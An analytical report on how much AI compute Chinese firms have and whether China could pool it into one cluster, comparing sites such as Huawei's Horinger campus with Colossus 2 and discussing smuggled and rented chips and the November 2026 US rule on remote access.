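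Z.ai, which has mostly rented its compute, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre containing only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to a Bloomberg story reported by Tom's Hardware. The story relies on one unnamed person and doesn't give the number of chips. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100e, six times as much as Huawei's campus has.

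Z.ai has probably filled no more than a small part of the site. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and network equipment for one gigawatt cost about $26 billion, while Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than $680 million on compute in 2025. The same Bloomberg source said that Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Filling a full gigawatt would take more than 600,000 chips if they drew as much power as those at Horinger.

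Other announcements are further from a working cluster. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the Chinese computer maker Sugon showed its Dawning 8000, a system for 100,000 AI chips, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. This does not establish that any customer has installed one at full size. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would be among the largest known groups of Huawei chips, but TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use them for inference.

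### Clusters abroad

The largest cluster available to a Chinese firm may be in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that DayOne's campus at Johor Bahru, near Singapore, has 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100e, seven times Horinger's compute. The chips are Nvidia H100s and B300s, so most of the capacity comes from a generation of chips that firms in China cannot legally buy.

About half of this total comes from four buildings that looked mostly complete in spring 2026. Epoch AI counts them as working from October, allowing three months to finish construction and three more to reach full capacity. Six other buildings, with 282,000 H100e, looked complete by January 2026, and DayOne's statements about its power capacity in Johor supported the estimate. Those six alone would give the campus more than three times as much compute as Horinger.

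The campus's users are less certain than its size. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user. The case that ByteDance uses the campus rests mainly on ChinaTalk's belief that ByteDance is DayOne's dominant customer. Even if that is right, DayOne has other sites, so we still wouldn't know how much of Nusajaya ByteDance rents. If it rented only half, it would have about 290,000 H100e there.

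ByteDance is the named user of a smaller project, the Blackwell systems that the Wall Street Journal reported in March. It planned to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysian data centres with the provider Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Those chips would come to about 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Horinger has now. The plan was still in progress when reported, and the chips may be at more than one site. ByteDance is also an occupant of Sedenak Tech Park, a former textile complex elsewhere in Johor, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*.

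Oracle, which agreed to lease chips to Tencent but later cancelled, has a campus in Batam, Indonesia. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capacity at 84,000 H100e but does not name a user, so there is no firm basis for attributing it to ByteDance or any other Chinese company.

Remote access is one of the two largest parts of ChinaTalk's April total for China, and Nusajaya makes that more plausible. But the chips that Chinese firms use remotely are outside Beijing's control, and the American rule of November 2026 could end that access.

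### The American sites and the pace of growth

Epoch AI's comparison, which put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's compute, is out of date. It was based on an estimate of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI has since raised to 1.475 million, with 1,246 MW of IT power. On the new estimate, Horinger has about 5.5% of Colossus 2's compute. The revision also puts Colossus 2 ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle campus in power.

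The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates for the four American sites with the most compute and for the three sites with comparable estimates that are used by, or linked to, Chinese firms.

| Site | Users | H100e | IT power | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | – |
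| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,746,000 in early 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | – |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown, possibly ByteDance | 584,000 | 473 MW | – |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei (owner of the chips) | 81,000 | 170 MW | 141,000 in early 2028 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Probably Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 MW | – |

Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much compute as Horinger. It has about 7.3 times the power, and its newer, more efficient Nvidia chips provide about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. Even if Huawei expanded Horinger to the same power with its current chips, the campus would have about 590,000 H100e, or 40% of Colossus 2.

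The five largest American campuses, including Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta with 769,000 H100e, have about 4.85 million H100e in total. That is slightly more than the high end of ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the compute available to China.

Sites of this size are very new. In August 2024 the largest was a Google campus at Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Elon Musk's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 the next month and 200,000 the following February. New Carlisle took the record with 300,000 in June 2025, and it changed hands several times before Colossus 2 passed a million in mid-2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the successive records and found that the largest site's compute had doubled every seven months:

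record in H100e ≈ 93,000 × 2^(months since August 2024 ÷ 7)

The formula gives about 1.4 million H100e for late November 2026, close to the latest estimate for Colossus 2. However, the fit covers less than two years of records, and a few very large projects determine it. Epoch AI's forecasts for single sites have had mixed success. Its June data forecast that Abilene would reach about a million H100e by November, which it did. Prometheus was forecast to reach a million in October, but the latest estimate puts it at only 770,000.

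The power record for AI clusters has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the compute record, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest of the growth in compute came from chips that do more arithmetic per watt. A Chinese developer can match the growth in power by building quickly, as Envision has done, but export controls prevent it from getting much of the improvement in chip efficiency.

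Horinger reached 81,000 H100e two years after Papillion. It should grow to 1.7 times its present size by early 2028. If the record cluster size kept doubling every seven months, it would grow almost sixfold in the same 18 months. Cottier and Bye reportedly expect the gap between the two countries to narrow but not close this decade, though Epoch AI's projections show the gap between their largest sites widening first. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had no working AI compute in the June data but was due to reach 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. If it does, Horinger will have less than 4% of the largest site's compute.

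### Shared campuses and undiscovered sites

These figures are all campus totals, and operators can divide a campus among many users and jobs, as Epoch AI notes. Horinger is probably divided this way. Local officials told ABC Color that more than 80% of the development zone's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 km away, which suggests that many customers share it.

The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, which is the largest training job that a Chinese company is reported to have run on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examined whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible. If the accelerators were Ascend 910Cs, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e, less than half as much as Huawei's Horinger campus.

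Conversely, the total for a single American site can understate how much compute a company has. New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which has facilities in three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). By October 2025, Anthropic was using a million Trainium2 chips across the project. The New Carlisle total therefore leaves out some of Anthropic's compute, though it doesn't necessarily understate how much Anthropic can use for one training run.

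There may also be large Chinese sites that nobody outside China has found. Horinger and Zhangbei together account for only about 4% of ChinaTalk's April total. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. Epoch AI finds many sites through permits and company statements, and permit documents are harder to obtain in some countries. Its older database of chip clusters does not help locate Chinese sites, because Epoch AI removed the names of the Chinese systems and rounded their specifications.

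Even so, China is unlikely to have a hidden cluster as large as Colossus 2. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, such a cluster would need about 3.1 gigawatts of IT power, more than Epoch AI projects for any American site it tracks, and its cooling equipment and substations would be hard to conceal. Newer Nvidia chips would need less than half as much power, but matching Colossus 2 would take 1.475 million H100e, more than twice the median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

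Official figures also make such a site unlikely in Inner Mongolia, the region with the largest known projects. ABC Color, citing the state news agency Xinhua, puts the region's total computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. Even if that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 370,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

A site two or three times the size of Horinger would be much easier to overlook, because it would need only 340 to 510 MW. Z.ai has reportedly switched on part of a larger data centre whose location is still not public.

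## Four views on pooling China's compute

Huawei's Horinger campus has about a twentieth of Colossus 2's compute, and no well-documented site in China is much larger. Analysts disagree about whether China could close that gap by pooling its chips and how much it would gain from doing so. Some think Beijing could concentrate its chips and reach the frontier, the level of the world's most capable models. Others think that China has too few good chips for pooling to matter, that a national network would make better use of them, or that competing labs serve the country better. The premises behind these views are numbered 1 to 15 below.

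### Beijing could concentrate its chips and reach the frontier

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) gave the most detailed version of this view in *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month account of the arrival of superhuman AI, based on their forecasts of compute and research. By mid-2026 in the story, China's leading AI company, the invented DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American models, mainly because it lacks compute. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and share their methods, data and chips. The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing.

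| Date in the story | China's AI compute | Share working for the collective | Chips in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million H100e, 12% of the world's | Almost 50% | Receives over 80% of new chips |
| End of 2026 | – | – | Receives over 90% of new chips |
| February 2027 | About 5 million H100e (implied) | – | 40% of the total: 2 million H100e, drawing 2 gigawatts |
| August 2027 | 10% of the world's | Almost all | More than half of the total |

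In this scenario, firms use half of China's existing chips for the collective without moving them to the zone, which fills with new chips. The firms share only ideas at first, but by the end of 2026 they also divide up tasks, so that one campus might pre-train a model while another produces training data and a third runs experiments. The rest of China's compute stays outside the collective at first because companies need it for services such as recommendation algorithms, and because much of it is scattered among many small clusters.

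The scenario's national totals have held up well. ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million H100e for April 2026, and the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million for the end of the year is close to the 5 million that the scenario implies for February. Filling the zone would be much harder, because it would take about 2 million H100e of new chips in eight months, all inside China, while the Institute for Progress expects Chinese chipmakers to add nearly 1 million in all of 2026.

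There was no public sign of such a zone by December 2026. The nearest thing is DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would equal roughly 80,000 H100e, or 4% of the fictional zone, and would serve a single company. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, presents the data centre as evidence that China's build-out has moved from planning to execution.

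Chinese labs were also still training separately. In December, Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* listed the main models trained on domestic chips, including Meituan's and a 285-billion-parameter China Telecom model trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. When MiniMax launched its M4 model, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 points out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power. His complaint suggests that China's leading labs were not sharing their chips.

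The events in the story could still happen later than it predicts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, found that events were moving at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events of mid-2026 would happen in spring 2027. But the grading covered predictions for 2025, before the story's nationalisation begins, and a political decision need not keep pace with technical progress.

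The AI Futures Project gave its reasoning in *Why America Wins*: "AI prowess depends on the amount of compute concentrated in a single project." It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. But the American share was divided among many companies. If China gathered two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company, a ratio of two to one or less.

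Pooling two-thirds of ChinaTalk's April total would give one Chinese project about 1.9 million H100e without any new chips, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This is the best numerical case for pooling, but the total includes smuggled and rented chips, and American labs have added compute since then.

Even with pooling, the scenario keeps China three to six months behind the United States through 2028, although it assumes that the United States enforces its export controls poorly and barely centralises. In the story, American officials prepare a possible response to Chinese pooling. They could use emergency powers to give rival companies' data centres to the leading American lab, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

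Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made a simpler version of the argument in 2024. He said that if Xi Jinping came to believe that more compute reliably produces better AI, Xi could put one company in charge and send every chip to one place. Patel said power would be no obstacle, because China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months, for example near the Three Gorges Dam. He suggested filling one with the million H20s that Nvidia was then shipping to China.

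In one cluster, those H20s would have equaled about 150,000 H100e. The largest known site in the world had about 80,000 in August 2024, so China could have had the largest known cluster. The same cluster would now have about a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2. Patel noted at the time that China had made no such push.

#### Huang's argument from cheap energy

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in April 2026 that China already has enough compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him whether selling China AI chips would help it train models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Huang answered that AI is "a parallel computing problem", meaning that many chips can work on parts of it at once. He argued that China could therefore make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many.

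Doing so would use far more electricity, which Huang thinks China can spare. American companies need efficient chips because they are short of power, while China has abundant energy and, according to Huang, empty data centres already connected to power. Huang also said that Huawei's networking experience would let it join many chips into one large machine, and that Chinese researchers could close much of the remaining gap with better algorithms.

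Part of the case is that Chinese factories are largely limited to the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking. As CFR points out, Nvidia last used 7-nanometre manufacturing for the A100, released in 2020, so Huang was generous in calling the technology "essentially Hopper", the generation of the H100. Huawei has made a faster chip with it than Nvidia did. Its 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak arithmetic performance, though DeepSeek's researchers measured its real performance at 60% of the H100's.

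Huang also said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute. Dylan Patel gave this some support in a later interview, putting its pre-training at under 200 megawatts for about two months. At the density of Anthropic's New Carlisle campus, 200 megawatts would support about 158,000 H100e, almost twice what Horinger has but less than 6% of ChinaTalk's April total. China might therefore be able to train a similar model by pooling only a small part of its chips, if they worked well together, but by the time it did, the leading models would be more advanced.

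Dwarkesh Patel mainly objected that there is no threshold at which a country has enough compute. More of it lets a lab reach a given capability sooner and then run more copies of the model, so an American lead of even a few months gives companies time to fix their software. Huang replied that China had already passed the level of compute that worried Patel. The two were partly answering different questions, because China could have enough compute to train a dangerous model and still be unable to catch up. Huang also has a commercial interest, because if China can manage without American chips, there is less reason to stop Nvidia from selling them.

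*AI 2027* presents the engineering as harder than Huang does. In the scenario, China's mixture of weaker chips strains the network and makes training slower and more prone to failure. DeepCent fixes most of these problems within about a month, using an AI model stolen from the leading American company.

Taken together, these arguments need six premises:

1. China has enough compute that a project with most of it would rival a leading American lab.
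2. New chips can reach one site fast enough to fill it.
3. Very large numbers of weaker chips can work as one machine, and cheap power makes them affordable to run.
4. Beijing can make firms give up their chips and work together.
5. The compute behind a single project largely determines how capable its models are.
6. One well-guarded site is easier to protect than many ordinary ones.

Huang's argument does not depend on the last premise, which comes from *AI 2027*. In that scenario, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has cut the zone's outside connections.

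### China has too few good chips for pooling to matter

ChinaTalk replied within about a week to Huang's claim that China makes at least 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. It pointed out that most of these chips control things like car engines and washing machines. No number of them could train an AI model. Only a small fraction of China's output is useful for AI, mainly Huawei's Ascends, which ChinaTalk put at roughly a million chips.

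ChinaTalk argued that Chinese companies could seriously rival American labs with weaker chips only by concentrating their compute more than any American lab does, even though they compete fiercely with one another. On this view, they would have to pool most of the country's chips just to roughly match one American lab.

ChinaTalk's reply also bears on what the United States should restrict, because it treats a concentration of the best chips as more worrying than a large total. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed export rules that would keep China's total AI compute below 10% of America's. He warned of "death by a thousand sub‐threshold chips", meaning that many weak chips could add up to a strong capability. By a simple count of H100e, China was probably already above that limit at the end of 2025, with about 2 million against at least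 15.4 million for American companies.

Chris McGuire of CFR argued in December 2025 that China cannot make enough chips to compensate for their lower quality. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as the highest public estimates suggested, and still found that the computing power it produces each year would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Putting all of Huawei's chips in one site would not help much if American companies were adding dozens of times as much compute.

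But McGuire's conclusion depends on export controls. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each would get 750,000. Any of the four could then build a data centre about half the size of today's Colossus 2 without using a rival's chips. McGuire expected Chinese labs to catch up faster still if they put the chips in a few places. So one can doubt that China has enough compute and still accept that concentrating it makes it more valuable.

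Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimated that China's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year. That would take about 420,000 Ascend 910Cs, each running nonstop at about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. But dozens of developers share the chips, much of the capacity goes to inference, and large Ascend clusters have tended to run far below their peak speed. If half the chips were used for inference and the rest ran at 30% of their peak, 1.5 × 10^27 operations a year would be left for training, or 15% of the theoretical figure. Blablová and Rahman concluded that the Ascends were probably not enough to create leading models.

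Of the losses in that list, pooling could reverse only the division of compute among developers. A commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimated in 2025 that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, which would have about the computing power of 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a single system, they would have matched OpenAI's Abilene site as then planned for summer 2026. The commenter thought it much more plausible that Huawei would sell the chips piecemeal.

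Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, replied directly to Huang's energy argument in ChinaTalk in late 2026. Qian wrote that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but uses almost two-thirds of it in industry. Cheap power can help China run inefficient chips, Qian argued, but it cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks, so Huang's argument holds only if China has spare chips to power.

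Recent delays at Chinese labs are consistent with a shortage. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind American ones, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six. It attributed this to American limits on rented chips and to new defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese labs could easily have replaced the rented chips at home, the limits should have mattered less. But the labs that suffered most own few chips, so their trouble could mean either that China has too few or that other firms are keeping theirs. Only a national shortage would count against pooling.

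The shortage may also be temporary. Dylan Patel said in 2026 that less than 10% of the power going into new AI data centres worldwide was in China, but expected Chinese production to rise sharply from 2028. The AI Futures Project thought that China might make large numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed weak. Three premises support the scarcity view:

7. Few of China's chips are both good enough to train a leading model and free for that work.
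8. Domestic production and permitted imports will stay too small to change this until at least 2028.
9. Weaker chips lose more of their value in a very large cluster than their peak speed suggests.

### A national network would make better use of the chips

Chinese planners want to pool compute, but their aim is to keep existing data centres busy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made this point about the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2026 to 2030, in *Forum*, a discussion published by Stanford's DigiChina project. She said planners hope to get more out of existing hardware by extending a national computing network that sends work to underused centres, supervising local governments' building projects more closely, and encouraging companies to use cloud services.

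This policy treats compute as a utility, like electricity. A factory or hospital could use it without owning chips or knowing which data centre was doing the work. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, finds that people in China increasingly regard AI as general-purpose infrastructure, and lists the "China Computing Net" among its foundations.

China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has drafted a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years and join scattered data centres into one grid by 2028, according to Wirebyte's *China plans $295B AI data center grid prioritizing local tech by 2028*. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build a national AI data center* gives the same cost, and both articles report that 80% of the technology would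 have to be Chinese. The plan was still a draft when these articles appeared.

Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030. That would be 5 million H100e if the ministry counts 8-bit operations and 9.9 million if it counts 16-bit ones. Either would be several times what Colossus 2 holds, but the target is national, and officials could meet it without building any very large cluster.

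The case for a network is strongest if many of China's chips are idle. If Corvino was right to assume that only 20% are in use at any moment, raising the share to 30% would add 280,000 H100e, more than three times Horinger's capacity, without any new chips. But no scheduling system could use the chips that are in transit or held in reserve.

A network could also help the leading labs indirectly. If a company moved its everyday inference to scattered centres, it could keep its best chips for training. Post-training may also suit a network, because scattered centres could handle the inference it involves. Qian reports a SemiAnalysis projection that post-training would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%.

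*AI 2027* includes both kinds of pooling. Its Chinese collective divides tasks between existing campuses while new chips go to the zone, and its leading American company trains on several campuses that billions of dollars' worth of fibre join almost into one. China's planners have described only the less demanding kind, in which each centre does its own job. The network view has three premises:

10. Many installed chips are idle, so better scheduling would add a lot of usable compute.
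11. Most valuable work fits inside one data centre or divides into parts that need little communication.
12. Owners will offer their spare capacity to a shared system, for payment or because officials require it.

### Competing labs serve China better

Supporters of the fourth view question whether China should want one giant cluster. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services (Chan, 2026). He said they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Chan also said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to AGI.

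Chan said Chinese companies were running several other races, the first of them for efficiency. Short of chips, Chinese labs have found ways to do more with each one. DeepSeek developed a form of "sparse attention", which reduces the calculations a model needs to handle long texts, and Z.ai and others adopted it, so labs can learn from one another without sharing hardware. More recently, according to Global Times, Yan said that a shortage of compute had led MiniMax to redesign its whole system, and that M4 was 55 times as efficient as the company's system of two months earlier.

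Chinese companies are also competing for users. They release many of their models for anyone to download, and Chan reported that these had overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Chinese firms are putting AI into physical products too, where the country's factories give it an advantage. The robot maker Unitree said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Success in these fields depends more on cheap models and widely available inference than on the largest possible training run.

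Competition may also help China find its best labs. In the 2024 discussion, Dylan Patel pointed out that centralising compute would give fewer people the chance to lead projects and try their own ideas. DeepSeek was doing excellent work at the time without obvious government support, but if officials had chosen a national champion, they might well have picked Alibaba or Baidu and given it DeepSeek's chips. In the same discussion, Jon Y, who runs the technology channel Asianometry, worried that a poor manager at the top would become a single point of failure, and that a giant cluster would attract sabotage.

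Dylan Patel estimated that a leading American lab uses about half of its compute for research, 40% for inference and only 10% for developing the final model. A Chinese project that used most of its chips for one training run would have few left for the experiments needed to work out how to train the model.

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls competition among Chinese AI companies "brutal". *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes national policy as "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism". These descriptions suggest that the network and competition views could be compatible, with the state providing shared infrastructure and many firms developing models on it.

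Chan's testimony is better evidence of what China is doing than of what would serve it best. Chan attributed the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of compute and capital. If chips became plentiful, Chinese companies might train much larger models. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about achieving AGI.

Not every Chinese founder favors more competition. Blablová and Rahman noted that state media have called the crowded market a "Hundred Model War" and that Baidu's chief executive warned that China had too many language models. He proposed building more applications rather than combining the labs' compute. Still, dozens of labs are likely to repeat many of the same experiments, which wastes chips in a country that has too few.

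Chan did identify one field in which China is running a "Manhattan Project-like program": the effort to make its own chips. Huawei has the lead role there in coordinating factories and equipment makers. Beijing can evidently organise many companies around one goal when it considers the goal important enough. So far it has done this to increase the supply of chips, and has left the labs to compete over how to use them. The case for competition needs three premises:

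13. China gains more from cheap, widely used models than from having the single most capable one.
14. Independent labs make more discoveries than one project would make with the same chips.
15. Compute spread over many firms and places is harder to disable through sabotage, attack or bad management.

### Where the views part

The four views partly overlap. CFR accepts that concentrating good chips would help Chinese labs, and the AI Futures Project accepts that China has much less compute than the United States. The four views differ on seven points.

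| Point | What is in dispute | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Usable quantity | How many of China's chips are suitable for one large training run and could be spared for it | 1, 7, 10 |
| New supply | Whether new chips could fill a very large site before American sites grow much bigger | 2, 8 |
| Engineering | Whether hundreds of thousands of weaker chips, or a million, could train one model efficiently | 3, 9 |
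| Distance | Whether distant data centres could share one training run or only do separate jobs | 11 |
| State power | Whether Beijing could make firms give up their chips, or persuade them to share | 4, 12 |
| Value of one run | Whether one very large run would be worth more than the experiments, smaller models and services it displaced | 5, 13, 14 |
| Vulnerability | Whether one guarded site would be safer than many scattered ones | 6, 15 |

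## How much of China's compute could go into one cluster

China's national totals overstate what a single training run could use. They include chips in other countries, chips that suit other work better and chips that companies need for their users. What remains after removing these is roughly:

compute for one run = (national total − chips abroad) × share suited to a large run × share that owners could spare

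Each case starts from a national total for 2026. The low case uses ChinaTalk's April figure of 2.8 million H100e, which leaves out everything added since. The middle case uses the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million for the end of the year, and the high case uses the total of about 6 million that ChinaTalk's November model implies. The evidence for the other inputs is weaker, and the share of compute that owners could spare is largely a guess.

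### Where the chips came from

In its April count, ChinaTalk gave an estimate and a range for each source of chips.

| Origin | H100e | Range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | H20, H800, A100 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | H100, H200, B200 |
| Home-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Recent Nvidia chips, mostly in South-East Asia |

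The estimate for legal purchases has the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Almost half of this compute, 224,000 H100e, is in H20s. H800s add 116,000, and most of the rest is in A100s and A800s, which use a 2020 design. ChinaTalk left out the H200. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have since entered mainland China under the new American licences. Many more are reportedly in Hong Kong (Hindustan Times), and Beijing could let them in.

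Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chips. Its 650,000 Ascend 910Cs amount to 499,000 H100e, and its 600,000 older 910Bs amount to 202,000. Nine other makers add about 204,000. The largest of these, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold some 470,000 chips, but each is equivalent to only 0.15 H100e.

The smuggled total is much less certain. ChinaTalk took an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and simulated 2025 from press reports and court cases. It raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of one alleged scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

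Epoch AI used two methods to reach its higher median of 660,000 H100e. First, it added up alleged cases of diversion and adjusted for undetected ones, guessing that about a quarter come to light. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000. The two results are fairly close for such indirect methods.

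However, about nine-tenths of the compute in the alleged smuggling cases comes from two companies, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed. In late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, which Epoch AI counts as 111,000 H100e. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged cases would total about 170,000 H100e instead of 280,000.

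### Chips rented abroad

Chips in Malaysia cannot join a cluster in China, so the total must exclude them. The Institute for Progress includes 1 million H100e of remote access in its 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. In November, ChinaTalk put remote access at about 1.2 million. Subtracting 1 million leaves 1.8 million H100e inside China in the low case and 3.6 million in the middle case. Subtracting 1.2 million leaves 4.8 million in the high case.

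Cloud companies do not publish how much US compute China rents from them. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from reported deals. The upper bound is an estimate of all the compute available to rent commercially, excluding what leading American labs use. King thought the true number was probably close to the lower bound.

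This subtraction removes some of Chinese firms' best compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips are a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is the 1.2 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Rented chips are mostly newer than those in China and are in larger clusters. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

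In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays matter little if the whole run takes place in Johor and the developers only monitor it from Beijing, though they would matter for a run split between China and Malaysia. By November ChinaTalk was treating rented clusters as a main source of training compute, which fits the reports from Chinese labs better.

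### The American rule on remote access

Chinese firms may soon lose much of this compute. A rule on remote access from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology.

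Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 0.1% of the compute at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large customer's compute across linked sites.

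The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company, even through an intermediary, the owner or operator needs permission for the new use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Providers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS guidance puts the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

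BIS will decide each application case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not say what BIS will consider. The rule also exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. That exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where DayOne's main customer is probably ByteDance. An inspector would find it hard to tell from outside whether a chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

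The agency's legal authority is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a muddled policy between strict enforcement and dealmaking the most likely outcome. It estimates that if the United States did enforce the rule strictly, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the US lead in compute over China in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold.

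Some companies are already acting as if the rule will take effect. Data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Separately, Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to firms outside China, though existing leases can continue, according to a Financial Times report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia has not confirmed the instruction.

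The labs that rely most on rented compute expect long delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Lin. Moonshot could need more than a year between major releases if it lost all its overseas compute. Kyle Chan told Lin that the limits would mainly affect the pre-training of flagship models. Large companies also expect to be affected. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, the Hindustan Times reported.

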